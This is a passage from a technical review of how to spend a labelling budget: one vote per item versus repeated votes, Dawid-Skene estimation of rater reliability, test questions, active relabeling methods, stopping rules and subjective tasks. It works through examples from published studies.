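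Shimizu and Wakabayashi trained networks from scratch with one, five, 20 or 50 votes per item on three image tasks and two tasks of finding names and technical terms in text. One vote per item was almost always best, even when raters were right only 30% of the time. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew. Lin and colleagues found the opposite trend, probably because the main problem at small budgets differed between the two studies. On an image task with 100 classes, 5,000 votes at 50 per image cover only 100 images, or about one per class. Lin and colleagues' two-class data needed far fewer examples, so their main problem was noisy labels.

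Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, made the most direct test with language models. With a budget of 12,000 votes, they compared labeling 12,000 items with one vote each against labeling 4,000 items by a majority of three. They sampled real votes from datasets that had several per item. The tasks were to detect offensive posts, decide whether one sentence follows from another, judge the sentiment of a text and find the answer to a question in a news article. The table gives the scores of their largest model, DeBERTa-XLarge (750 million parameters). The last column shows an ideal case in which all 12,000 items had reliable labels, usually based on three to five votes each.

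| Task | 12,000 items, one vote | 4,000 items, three votes | 12,000 items, reliable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts | 86.0 | 84.5 | 86.2 |
| Sentence inference | 87.4 | 86.1 | 88.3 |
| Sentiment | 72.7 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Question answering | 50.3 | 47.9 | 52.3 |

Single labels also gave better results with the two smaller models, including a simple bag-of-words classifier, so they did better in all 11 combinations of model and task. This consistency is more convincing than any single result. Some of the individual gaps are weak evidence because question-answering scores varied by about 4.5 points between training runs.

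A mixed plan did slightly better on average. Chen and colleagues labelled 10,000 items once, then bought two more votes on each of the 1,000 items whose labels looked most suspicious. When they chose the 1,000 items at random instead, the results were worse than with single labels throughout, though they checked this only with a mid-sized model.

These models could easily have memorised the wrong labels. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, and they stopped training once performance on separate data no longer improved. *REALM*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning language models with noisy labels, shows the risk of not stopping early. On its smallest dataset, 450 medical questions that 200 training steps covered about 28 times, every method that trained on the raw labels got worse as training went on.

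Pretraining may reduce the benefit of labeling more items. When Shimizu and Wakabayashi fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge film reviews, it made little difference whether they collected one vote per review or 20. They suggest that BERT could learn the task from relatively few examples. Chen and colleagues' models were also pretrained, but most of their tasks were harder, so there was more to gain from extra items. By the same reasoning, extra items may help today's more capable models less on tasks they already do well.

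Recent projects have tended to adopt single labels without testing the alternative. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) describes an image classifier for which 96% of labels came from a single vote. Roughly doubling the training set, from 6,147 images to the full pool, raised accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, but the experiment didn't test using those votes for repeated labels instead. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of labels for models that find relevant passages for a search query, and found that covering more queries worked better than marking more passages per query. This supports wide coverage but doesn't test repeated votes, because each extra label marked a new passage instead of checking an existing label.

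### Keeping votes separate or merging them

A project that has bought several votes per item can train on all of them or merge them into one label. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on the same items and votes in *To Aggregate or Not?*, so their results don't directly show how many items to buy. In their theory, training on separate votes works better when raters are often wrong or there are few votes per item. Merging works better as the number of votes per item grows, because the merged labels are then nearly all correct.

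The experiments give better evidence for merging votes when there are many than for keeping them separate when there are few. On images with three human votes each, with about 18% of the votes wrong, ordinary training reached 89.8% accuracy on separate votes and 89.5% on majority votes. Wei and colleagues count this as a win for separate votes, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.71). On images with about 50 votes each and fewer mistakes, merging won by one to two percentage points when they used 49 votes per image, and its advantage with many votes was statistically significant.

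Sheng and colleagues had tried something similar by giving the tree weighted copies of each example, one for each label the example had received. At p = 0.6 this did at least as well as majority voting, and usually better, but at p = 0.8 it made no difference. A project that stores every vote can try both methods at no extra annotation cost.

### When repeated labels win

Repeated labels are most likely to produce a better classifier than single labels when new items are expensive or scarce, when the learner tends to memorise individual labels, or when raters make one kind of mistake more than another. Raters also need to be accurate enough for a majority vote to correct their mistakes, but not so accurate that there are few mistakes to correct.

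Cost affects the choice between single and repeated labels most directly. If an item costs ρ times as much as a vote, an item with K votes costs as much as (ρ + K)/(ρ + 1) items with one vote each. Collecting three votes on an item therefore means giving up two other single-vote items if items are free, one if an item costs the same as a vote, and less than a fifth of one if an item costs ten times as much as a vote.

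Sheng and colleagues tested this with items that cost three times as much as a vote, so one item with five votes cost the same as two items with one vote each. At p = 0.6, repeated labels did better on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other, and their advantage tended to grow with spending. At p = 0.8, they also became more attractive as items became more expensive. The classifiers were again decision trees, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other learners.

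Extra votes can have limited value even when they are free. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, reliable labels on all 12,000 items raised DeBERTa-XLarge's scores by only 0.2 to 2.0 points over single votes. That is roughly the most that more votes on the same items could have added for those tasks.

Labelling each item only once can also use up the available items. The mushroom dataset left about 5,700 examples for training, and in the 2010 experiments the single-label strategy used them all while the repeated-label strategy could still add votes. A hospital with 450 suitable scans would run out of new ones after 450 votes. It would also be training on a small dataset, where a flexible model can easily memorise labelling mistakes.

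Test labels need separate treatment because scoring a classifier against them involves no pooling. If 20% of the test labels in a two-class task are wrong, a perfect classifier scores about 80%, however large the test set is. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on German-language TikTok, used more votes for its test set than for its training set. It collected one vote on each of 3,800 training items and three or six on each of 1,200 test items. An expert's labels matched the majority votes better than individual raters' votes (agreement beyond chance of 0.73 versus 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

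## Estimating how reliable each rater is

Votes on shared items also help a project identify careless or biased raters. If every item gets one vote, the project can't easily tell a rater who clicks at random from one who got unusual items. When several people vote on the same items, the random clicker disagrees with the others far more often than they disagree with each other. The project can then discount that rater's votes on every item, including those nobody else saw.

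### The Dawid–Skene procedure

Doctors who assess the same patient may record different answers, and often nobody knows which is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each doctor's error rates even then. The procedure gives every rater an *error table*, which lists how likely the rater is to give each answer for each possible true answer.

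Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each judge whether four posts are harmful.

| Post | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Share of votes for "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmful | safe | 67% |
| 2 | safe | safe | harmful | 33% |
| 3 | safe | safe | harmful | 33% |
| 4 | safe | harmful | harmful | 67% |

The project starts by guessing the true labels from the vote shares, so post 4 starts with a 67% chance of being harmful.

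Next, it estimates the error tables as though those chances were correct. The chances add up to two harmful posts and two safe ones. Ana answered "safe" on posts 2, 3 and 4, which together count as 1⅓ harmful posts and 1⅔ safe ones, so Ana's estimated chance of saying "safe" is 2/3 for a harmful post and 5/6 for a safe one. By the same calculation, Ben says "harmful" about 2/3 of harmful posts and 1/3 of safe ones. Cleo says it about 2/3 of harmful posts and 5/6 of safe ones, so a "harmful" from Cleo is already weak evidence that a post is safe.

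The tables then determine how much each vote counts. For post 4, the two possibilities come to

harmful: 1/2 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148

safe: 1/2 × 5/6 × 1/3 × 5/6 = 0.116

The first factor is the estimated share of posts of that kind, and the others are the chances that Ana, Ben and Cleo would vote as they did. The new chance that post 4 is harmful is 0.148/(0.148 + 0.116), or 56%.

The project updates the other posts in the same way, re-estimates the error tables and repeats. Over the next four rounds, post 4's chance of being harmful falls to 46%, 30%, 10% and 1%, so the project labels it safe even though two of the three raters marked it harmful. In the final tables, Ana is always right, Ben wrongly marks one of three safe posts as harmful, and Cleo is always wrong, perhaps because Cleo mixed up the two buttons.

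Four posts are far too few to justify such certainty. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) warn that this way of fitting the tables often gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. By default, their software adds the equivalent of eight imaginary votes per rater for each true answer, 60% of them correct. With these votes, post 4 stays slightly more likely to be harmful than safe. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) describes a quicker version that replaces each post's probabilities with its most likely answer after each round. On this table, it would always keep the majority verdict, because Ben would look perfect after the first round.

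The votes are equally consistent with every label being reversed, in which case Cleo would be the perfect rater and Ana would always be wrong. The procedure rules this out only by starting from the vote shares, so it relies on raters being right more often than not.

Estimating rater reliability brings modest gains when each item has few votes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation with five expert and seven mediocre raters. With three votes per item, majority voting recovered 85.4% of the labels and Dawid–Skene 88.7%. The advantage grew to about 9 to 11 percentage points when raters made one kind of mistake more than the other, because Dawid–Skene's error tables can capture that pattern, which is lost when votes are only counted.

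Few projects use Dawid–Skene to estimate rater reliability. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of 591 papers that introduced text datasets, found that 68 used majority voting and only two used Dawid–Skene.

### How many votes a crowd needs

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, worked out how the necessary number of votes depends on the crowd. They consider items with two possible answers, all equally hard, and a rater j who is right with probability p_j. They define the quality of the crowd as

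q = the average of (2p_j − 1)² over raters.

Someone who guesses contributes 0 to this average, q, and someone who is always right contributes 1. In the worst case, even the best method needs a number of votes per item proportional to (1/q) ln(1/ε) to reduce the share of wrong verdicts to ε. Karger and colleagues' algorithm, which like Dawid–Skene alternates between estimating the items' correct answers and the raters' reliability, needs only a constant multiple of that number. Majority voting needs a number proportional to (1/q²) ln(1/ε).

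For example, suppose 30% of raters always know the answer and the rest guess, so q = 0.3. A project that knew which raters were guessing would lack a reliable vote only when all K votes on an item came from guessers, and it would then be wrong half the time. Its error rate would be ½ × 0.7^K, which falls below 1% with 11 votes per item. Majority voting would need almost 60. If only 15% of raters knew the answers, a project that could identify the guessers would need 25 votes, and majority voting would need about 240. Halving the share of raters who know the answers therefore roughly doubles the votes needed when the guessers are known and quadruples the votes needed for majority voting.

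Average accuracy does not determine q. In the crowd where 30% know the answers, raters are right 65% of the time on average. If every rater were right 65% of the time, q would be only 0.09, and there would be no better raters to favour. Estimating reliability therefore helps most when raters differ widely in accuracy.

A project can learn these differences only if each rater votes on enough items. The 1/q result requires at least 1 + 1/q votes from each person, or about four or five when q is 0.3. If raters cast only a few votes each, the requirement for Karger and colleagues' algorithm goes back to 1/q². For large projects, they found that it does better than majority voting only when

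(K − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1,

where r is the number of votes per rater. With one vote per person or one vote per item, the left side is zero.

In a test of the algorithm on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 28 workers each answered 50 questions about which of two colours was closer to a third. In this test, q was about 0.175. The formula predicted that the algorithm would overtake majority voting at around five votes per item, but it took eight.

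The result is more useful for estimating how costs grow than for deciding how many votes to buy. For q = 0.3 and 1% error, Karger and colleagues' guarantee requires about 565 votes per item, far more than their simulations suggest a project would need. They also assumed that raters come and go anonymously, whereas a project with 20 regular raters can identify the good ones and give them more of the work.

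### Judging raters from single votes

Dawid–Skene can't estimate how reliable raters are when each item has only one vote. Its starting guess for each item is that single rater's answer, so every rater appears to be perfect.

Khetan and colleagues replace the missing second vote with the prediction of a classifier, which draws on other people's votes on similar items. Their algorithm works as follows:

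1. Train a classifier on the votes as they stand.
2. Use the classifier to predict a label for each training item, and treat the predictions as the truth.
3. Fill in each rater's error table by comparing the rater's votes with the predictions.
4. Use the tables to calculate the probability of each possible true label, given the votes on the item and who cast them.
5. Train the classifier again, weighting each possible label by its probability.

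In a two-class task with equally common classes, a vote for "cat" from a rater who is right 90% of the time becomes 90% "cat" and 10% "dog". The same vote from a rater who guesses becomes 50% "cat" and 50% "dog" and has no influence on the classifier. Two rounds of training were enough in the experiments.

The method fails if the classifier memorises the votes, because its predictions then match every rater's votes and all the raters look perfect again. It also needs many votes from each rater, since someone who clicks at random will stand out after 500 votes but not after three.

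The 82.5% accuracy threshold for labelling each item once comes from a theorem about this algorithm. The theorem covers two equally common classes, and the threshold also assumes equally accurate raters. With 100 raters and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 4.8 million votes, or 48,000 per rater, which is far more than the experiments used.

Their ten-class image task used 50,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and 100 simulated raters, each of whom either always knew the answer or always guessed. With one vote per photograph, or about 500 per rater, the algorithm did almost as well as a version that had the raters' true error tables. When the raters instead knew some classes and guessed on others, the tables were harder to estimate and its advantage over other methods shrank. With many votes per photograph, ordinary Dawid–Skene did as well as the algorithm.

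Khetan and colleagues then ran an experiment on ImageNet with 1,000 simulated raters, keeping the total at 1.2 million votes and varying the number of votes per image from one to nine. As in their other experiments, one vote per image gave the lowest error. They made the task easier by having raters confuse each class with only a few others. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a full table of how often a rater labels each class as each of the 1,000 classes has a million entries, too many to estimate from 1,200 votes per rater.

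The gain was smaller with real raters. Khetan and colleagues used MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs, with about nine votes per image. They measured performance by the F1 score, which is higher when a classifier finds the objects in a picture without naming objects that aren't there.

| Training labels | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.447 |
| Khetan and colleagues' algorithm | 0.451 |
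| True labels | 0.512 |

The algorithm closed less than a quarter of the gap between majority votes and true labels. It outperformed majority voting and Dawid–Skene by a larger margin when each image had only a few votes.

### Test questions and shared subsets

A project team can also check its raters without collecting several votes on most items. One common method is to mix in test questions with known answers.

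Every test question uses up a vote that could have gone to a new item. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, calculated the best number for estimates of quantities such as prices, where each person tends to guess too high or too low by a fixed amount. If each rater answers L questions, k of them tests, the mean squared error is proportional to

(1 + 1/k)/(L − k).

The error is smallest when the number of test questions is roughly the square root of the total number of questions a rater answers. Someone who answers 100 questions should get about nine test questions. With one, the error would be about 65% higher, and with 30 it would be about 20% higher. A project that also compares raters' answers on ordinary items needs even fewer test questions, provided its statistical model of the raters is right.

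*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that raters may recognise test questions that come from a small pool, and that true answers are hard to obtain for the tasks that projects usually give to crowds.

Preference data makes the second problem worse, because people can reasonably prefer different responses. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend testing raters with comparisons that look ordinary but have a highly certain answer. They found that these comparisons revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people which answer to give.

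A test with a pass mark of eight out of ten shows why the expected responses need to be certain. If careful raters choose the expected response 95% of the time, about 99% of them pass, compared with 5% of people who click at random. If careful raters choose it only 60% of the time, just 17% of them pass.

Test questions don't work when chatbot users judge answers to their own prompts, because the company doesn't control what they ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking one response from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. If attentive users choose the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, from 0 to 1, chooses it with probability

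½ + η(μ − ½).

When μ is 0.7, an attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a random clicker picks it 50% of the time. This gap is about four standard errors after 100 votes, but little more than one after ten. The company also has to learn μ from another source, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6 or barely attentive with μ at 1.

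Another cheap check is to collect several votes on a small subset of items and one vote on the rest. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* found that 91 of 288 reported agreement figures came from a subset, with a median size of 200 items. It recommends about 500 items to estimate agreement to within 0.05 when the true agreement is around 0.8. Three votes on each of 500 items would take only 1,000 extra votes out of a budget of 30,000.

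Such a subset measures the project's overall agreement well, but it may not measure individual raters well. If 20 raters all vote on the same 50 items, the project uses 1,000 votes and can estimate how often each rater matches the consensus with a standard error of about six percentage points. If 3,000 raters cast ten votes each, none of them can vote on all 50 items.

Experts can also inspect a sample of finished labels. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) shows that a project can inspect up to 50% fewer items if it only needs to decide whether a batch is good enough, rather than estimate its error rate. But a larger sample can't correct for lenient inspectors. The creators of TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations, inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of 6.7%. Other researchers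 later checked the whole dataset and found a rate of 23.9%, a difference much too large to be sampling error.

### When a minority looks unreliable

These methods can misclassify a consistent minority view as poor work. Cleo's votes would be the same if Cleo had understood the task but had the opposite idea of what counts as harmful.

Suppose 70% of raters always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer detailed ones. Raw votes between a short answer and a detailed one would split 70–30. Dawid–Skene would estimate that the short answer is always better and that the 30% are always wrong. It would then treat a minority rater's vote for the detailed answer as evidence for the short one, and assign near-certainty to labels that 30% of raters disagree with.

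The distortion is milder when tastes overlap, but still large. If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, the procedure weights a rater's vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's estimated accuracy. A rater who matches the consensus 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who matches it 60% of the time gets 0.4. It would take at least six 60% raters to outvote one 90% rater, even if all of them answered carefully.

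Karger and colleagues openly accept this consequence. One way they justify assuming that raters lean towards the right answer is to define the right answer as whatever most of the crowd believes. This definition is reasonable for comparing colours, but for tasks without a single right answer it assumes what it is meant to justify.

Researchers now apply the same ideas to preference data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses Dawid–Skene error tables to score raters on comparisons and discards comparisons whose estimated true answer is a tie. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates the reliability of each comparison instead of each rater. It assumes that most comparisons are reliable and reduces the weight of the minority that don't fit, so a vote that reflects an unusual taste can lose influence just as a careless one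 can. Cai and Li's method has a similar weakness, because a user who often likes the weaker model's style looks inattentive.

Test questions with near-unanimous answers are safer because raters with unusual tastes can still pass them. They show whether a rater is paying attention, but not how well the rater judges difficult items.

Overlap can also help if the project team compares the outvoted raters with each other. Two people who click at random agree on about half of their shared comparisons, while two people with the same minority taste agree on nearly all of them. If 30% of raters share a taste, about 9% of randomly chosen pairs will both have it, so a modest amount of overlap may be enough to detect the shared taste.

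Ghafouri and colleagues instead suggest scoring raters by how consistent they are with themselves over time, across rewordings, and when the two responses swap places. Someone with unusual but stable preferences would score well, but so would someone who always picks the longer response without reading either.

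## Choosing which items deserve another vote

Giving every item the same number of votes often means paying for votes that cannot change the label. With K = 3, the third vote cannot change the majority when the first two agree. If raters are right 70% of the time, the first two agree on 58% of items. Skipping the third vote on those items saves about a fifth of the votes and gives the same labels.

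A fixed K is even less suitable when some items are much harder than others. In *How Many Workers to Ask?*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) give examples from rating search results. One or two raters are enough to confirm that facebook.com is a good result for "facebook", but solarstorms.org for "solar storms" needs more because some raters won't know the topic. They also examined 2,700 items from a Microsoft labelling platform, each with at least 50 votes, and measured the gap in vote share between each item's two most popular answers. The gaps were spread almost evenly over a wide range, so no single K would have suited every item. However, the platform had used these items to train and check raters, so the mix of easy and hard items may differ in ordinary work.

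Projects rarely know in advance which items are hard. They have to judge this from the votes as they arrive, from a classifier's predictions, or from both.

### Uncertain votes and uncertain models

Sheng and colleagues found that buying more votes for the items whose existing votes are most mixed produced worse labels, in the long run, than giving every item the same number of votes. When raters are right only 60% of the time, an item may have 600 votes for one answer and 400 for the other. The majority answer is almost certainly correct, but the votes will always look mixed. A project that follows this rule keeps buying votes for a few such items and never returns to items where the first three raters all made the same mistake.

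Their alternative is to estimate the probability that the current majority is on the wrong side. The method first treats every possible share of positive votes, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. It then updates on the votes and calculates the probability that the true share lies on the other side of 50% from the majority.

| Votes | Majority's share | Label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 100% | 6% |
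| 2–1 | 67% | 31% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 34% |
| 30–20 | 60% | 8% |
| 600–400 | 60% | almost 0% |

A second score, model uncertainty, ignores the item's votes. Ten decision trees trained on the data each give a probability that the item is positive, and the score is highest when their average is 50%. The combined score is the geometric mean of the two:

√(label uncertainty × model uncertainty).

Suppose an item has a 2–1 vote but the trees average 95% for one answer, so its model uncertainty is 0.05. Its combined score is √(0.31 × 0.05), or about 0.12. An item with a 3–0 vote on which the trees average 50% scores √(0.06 × 0.5), or about 0.18, so it gets the next votes even though its first three were unanimous.

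Sheng and colleagues tested the scores on their 12 datasets, using decision trees and simulated raters who were right 60% of the time. They started every item with three votes, then added two more at a time. Average accuracy was 73.7% when all items received votes in turn, 76.4% with label uncertainty, 78.8% with model uncertainty and 79.5% with the combined score. The combined score gave higher accuracy than giving votes in turn on every dataset, while model uncertainty alone gave lower accuracy on two.

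The combined score does not account for confident disagreement between the model and the raters. If three raters call a post harmful and the trees give it a 95% probability of being safe, both uncertainties are low, so the item gets a low priority. But such a disagreement is a good reason to check the votes.

### Weighing a new item against a second vote

Sheng and colleagues' scores rank only items that already have votes. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Re-Active Learning*, studied the wider choice between a first vote on a new item and another vote on an old one.

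They first showed that standard active learning can get stuck when it can either label a new item or buy another vote on an old one. A common method asks for a label on the item the classifier is least sure about. That item may already have several votes that agree, so another vote probably won't change its majority label. The classifier then stays the same, the item remains the most uncertain, and the project buys another vote on it. Methods that choose the vote expected to reduce the classifier's errors most can get stuck too. If labelling any new item looks likely to make the classifier slightly worse in the short run, a vote that changes nothing looks like the best purchase.

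Lin and colleagues proposed *impact sampling*, which selects the item whose next vote could change the classifier most. For each candidate item, the method retrains the classifier twice, once assuming a positive vote and once assuming a negative one, and counts how many predictions change on a sample of items.

A single vote often has no immediate effect, because an item with two positive votes stays positive whatever the third rater answers. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate the effect of reversing an item's label and divide it by the number of votes needed to reverse it. If reversing the label would change 6% of predictions and take three votes, the item scores 2% per vote. A new item whose first vote would change 3% of predictions is a better use of the budget.

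In simulations with 90 features, 75% accurate raters and a budget of 1,000 votes, impact sampling trained a better logistic regression classifier than the alternatives, including active learning that labelled each item once. With only ten features, all the methods did about equally well. With real votes, impact sampling was significantly better at detecting sentences that state where someone was born, but its advantage in classifying photographs of galaxies was not significant.

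The method is also slow. Even with logistic regression, which is quick to train, choosing 1,000 votes for the sentence task took over seven hours. That is about 26 seconds per vote, roughly as long as a person would need to label a sentence. Retraining a large neural network twice for every candidate would take far longer than collecting the votes it saved.

### ActiveLab and Deep Active Re-Labeling

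Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, avoid most of this retraining by choosing votes in batches. After each batch, they train the classifier and estimate a consensus label for every item that has votes. They then score all the items, and those with the lowest scores get the next votes. An item's score is

(w_m p_m + w_a/C + Σ w_j p_j) / (w_m + w_a + Σ w_j),

where C is the number of possible answers. The classifier gives the consensus label a probability of p_m, and p_j is the probability that the label is right judging only by rater j's vote. The weights w_m and w_j reflect how reliable the classifier and each rater seem to be, and w_a is the average rater's weight. The w_a/C term keeps the score low when an item has few votes. For an item with no votes, the classifier's preferred answer serves as the consensus and the sums over raters disappear.

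For example, suppose there are two possible answers, all the weights are 1, raters match the consensus 80% of the time, and the classifier gives its answer a probability of 90%. An item with no votes scores (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70. An item with one vote that matches the classifier's answer scores 0.73, so the item with no votes gets the next vote. If the one vote differs from the classifier's answer, that item's score falls to 0.53 and it gets the next vote instead. ActiveLab therefore detects the disagreements that Sheng and colleagues' combined score misses.

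Goh and Mueller tested the method on robot sensor readings with simulated raters and on photographs with human votes. In both tests, it produced more accurate classifiers than several common active-learning methods.

They also varied the raters' error rate on the robot data and compared ActiveLab with a method that only labelled new items. ActiveLab did at least as well at every error rate, and its advantage grew as raters made more mistakes. They concluded that repeated labels seem vital when more than 20% of votes are wrong.

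That conclusion is too general for the evidence. The two methods also scored items differently, so some of the gain may have come from choosing better new items. The classifier was an ensemble of decision trees, the kind of flexible learner that benefited from repeated labels in the 2014 experiments by Lin, Mausam and Weld. Goh and Mueller's result is largely compatible with those experiments, although they present it as contradicting them.

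In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) instead send suspicious items back to the same rater. In their opening demonstration, they set aside 20% of a fixed budget for these repeats. A neural network learns representations of the images, and a second classifier uses them to draw boundaries between the classes. The method looks for items close to a boundary and items whose labels differ from those of similar items, and it allows at most three repeats per item.

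The experiments used four image datasets with 30% of labels wrong. On handwritten digits, the final classifier was 95% accurate with the paper's method, 91% when ActiveLab chose the repeats and 88% when the choice was random. In a harder test, the simulated rater confused particular pairs of digits, such as 1 and 7. Accuracy was then 84.9% with the paper's method, 83.7% with ActiveLab and 70.1% when the whole budget went on new items. With only 10% of labels wrong, the methods for choosing repeats differed very little.

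These gains depend on the simulated rater's errors being independent from one vote to the next. Forhad and Shi argue that asking one rater repeatedly is therefore equivalent to asking several raters. That may hold for slips, but not when the rater misunderstands the task.

### Stopping when enough raters agree

Stopping rules need no classifier. The project collects votes on an item one at a time and stops once they agree well enough.

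Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, used such a rule to build a dataset of paraphrases in news interviews. Raters read what a guest said and what the host replied, then decided whether the host had paraphrased any of it. The researchers first collected 20 or 21 votes on each of 100 exchanges. They used these votes to simulate three ways of allocating raters:

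- the same number of raters for every item;
- adding raters until a set number agreed;
- adding raters until the entropy of the votes, a measure of how mixed they are, fell below a threshold.

The researchers wanted at least 90% of the majority labels to match those from the full set of votes, using an average of no more than eight votes per item. They also set a minimum for how reliably the combined votes would agree if the process were repeated. The two adaptive approaches offered a better balance between the number of votes and label quality than collecting a fixed number of votes per item. The rule they chose collects at least three votes, then stops when entropy falls below 0.8 or the item has 15 votes. In the simulation, it needed about 6.8 raters per item.

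Liao and colleagues instead cancel votes that a platform has already planned. Their model uses the image and the rater's record to predict the risk that the rater will disagree with the majority, and the platform cancels the vote if that risk is high enough. It always keeps votes on items that have fewer than three votes so far or more than 20% dissent.

They simulated this on about a million votes that 94 raters had cast on images of street scenes, answering questions such as whether an object was a human. After 36 hours of ordinary voting, the model began cancelling votes and updated its predictions every hour. It could cancel 35% of all votes while leaving more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged, which would have saved about 92 hours of work. With daily updates, it could cancel only about 13%.

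The test was easy to pass because cancelling a vote that would have gone against the majority can never change the majority. The method does harm only when its predictions are wrong. Liao and colleagues found that it preserved more majority labels than cancelling votes at random, but they did not compare it with a simple stopping rule. Raters agreed with the majority about 96% of the time. If that rate held for every item, a project that planned five votes per item and stopped as soon as three agreed would save about 37% of its votes without changing any majority. The prediction model may therefore add little on tasks this easy, at least where the platform can collect votes one at a time.

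### Contested items

Two exchanges from the paraphrase study show how a stopping rule treats easy and contested items. In the first, a guest says "We have been the punching bag of the president", and the host replies that the president has been using Chicago as a punching bag. Suppose 95% of raters would call this a paraphrase. In the second, the guest says "Maybe the money will help" and the host answers "It can't hurt, let's put it that way." Nine of 20 raters called this a paraphrase, so suppose the true share is 45%.

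Wegmann and colleagues use an entropy threshold that stops voting on an item when the minority's share falls below about 24%, which can happen at 3–0, 4–1, 7–2 or 10–3. Otherwise, voting continues until the item has 15 votes.

The first exchange will probably get three yes votes, and the project then stops collecting votes on it. The second might get one yes and two noes, so the project collects more. A fourth vote makes the count 2–2, and a fifth makes it 3–2. The count might be 5–5 after ten votes and 8–7 after 15, when the money for this item runs out.

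| | Easy item (95–5) | Contested item (55–45) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of votes | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| Chance of stopping after three votes | 86% | 26% |
| Chance of using all 15 votes | 0.1% | 50% |
| Chance that the less popular answer wins | under 0.1% | 36% |

If a project has equal numbers of these two kinds of item, about three-quarters of the votes go to the contested ones, where they help little. With a fixed three votes, the less popular answer would win on a contested item 43% of the time. Nearly seven extra votes per item lower that figure by only about seven percentage points.

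The main weakness of adaptive rules is that they treat a split vote as a sign that more votes are needed to find the right answer. If raters firmly disagree, there may be no right answer to find, but the item keeps getting more votes.

The more elaborate scores have the same weakness to different degrees. When raters are evenly divided, Sheng and colleagues' label uncertainty averages about 25% however many votes the project buys, so the item still ranks above one with a 3–0 vote. Impact sampling is less affected because one label's lead on such an item tends to grow slowly by chance. After 100 votes, that lead is typically about eight votes, so reversing the label would take many more votes and the item's score is low.

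Goh and Mueller designed ActiveLab to move on from items that many raters have disputed. Their formula can do this when there are many possible answers, but not when there are only two. In the earlier example, an item with 20 votes split 10–10 scores 0.52, below both the new item and the item whose only vote contradicts the classifier. Further votes that split evenly push the score closer to 0.5, the lowest possible value. Their experiments used tasks with four and ten classes, not two. Preference comparisons usually have two answers, so a project that uses such a score to select them could spend heavily on the most divisive pairs.

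The extra votes are useful if the goal is to measure how opinion divides. Wegmann and colleagues inspected 100 votes and judged 90% of them at least plausible, so they attributed most of the disagreement to the task rather than to careless raters. But a stopping rule distorts the vote distribution, because it ends voting when the first few raters happen to agree. On the 55–45 exchange, voting would stop at 3–0 or 4–1 about 45% of the time, and the dataset would record a nearly even split as a clear verdict.

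A project that needs only a verdict on each item must also have a way to stop collecting votes without reaching one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, studied the same problem using repeated answers from a language model instead of human votes. They proved that, with two possible answers, every stopping rule needs steeply more votes as the split gets closer to even. Their rule can therefore leave a question unanswered when the budget looks too small. On a set of school mathematics problems, it used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed eight per question, but left 18.8% of the questions unanswered.

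The paraphrase project could do something similar by stopping at five votes and setting aside any item still split 3–2. It would set aside the contested exchange 55% of the time and the easy one 2% of the time. The contested exchange would take an average of 4.5 votes instead of 9.7. For each item set aside, the project could then check whether the instructions were unclear, ask an expert, or accept that raters disagree and keep their votes as they are.

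## Subjective tasks, where votes have no single right answer

Keeping a divided item's votes as they are changes what the project is trying to measure. If 70% of the population would find a joke funny and 30% wouldn't, the project's goal is to estimate that 70–30 split.

A single vote is an unbiased but coarse sample of that distribution. If similar items divide people in similar ways, a model can learn the distribution from one vote on each of many items. Measuring how people divide on one item takes many votes on that item.

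### One joke seen through 1, 5 and 20 votes

The table shows what a project might conclude about the joke after asking 1, 5 or 20 randomly chosen people.

| Votes | Possible estimates of the "funny" share | Standard error | Chance of landing within 15 points of 70% | Chance that the votes are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% or 100% | 46 points | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% | 20 points | 67% | 17% |
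| 20 | every multiple of 5% | 10 points | 92% | under 0.1% |

All three estimates are right on average, but a single vote always makes the joke look uncontroversial, and five votes do so about one time in six. In *More Labels or Cases?*, Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues warn against using either the majority vote or the raw vote shares to measure how uncertain an item's label is, and instead fit a statistical model to the votes.

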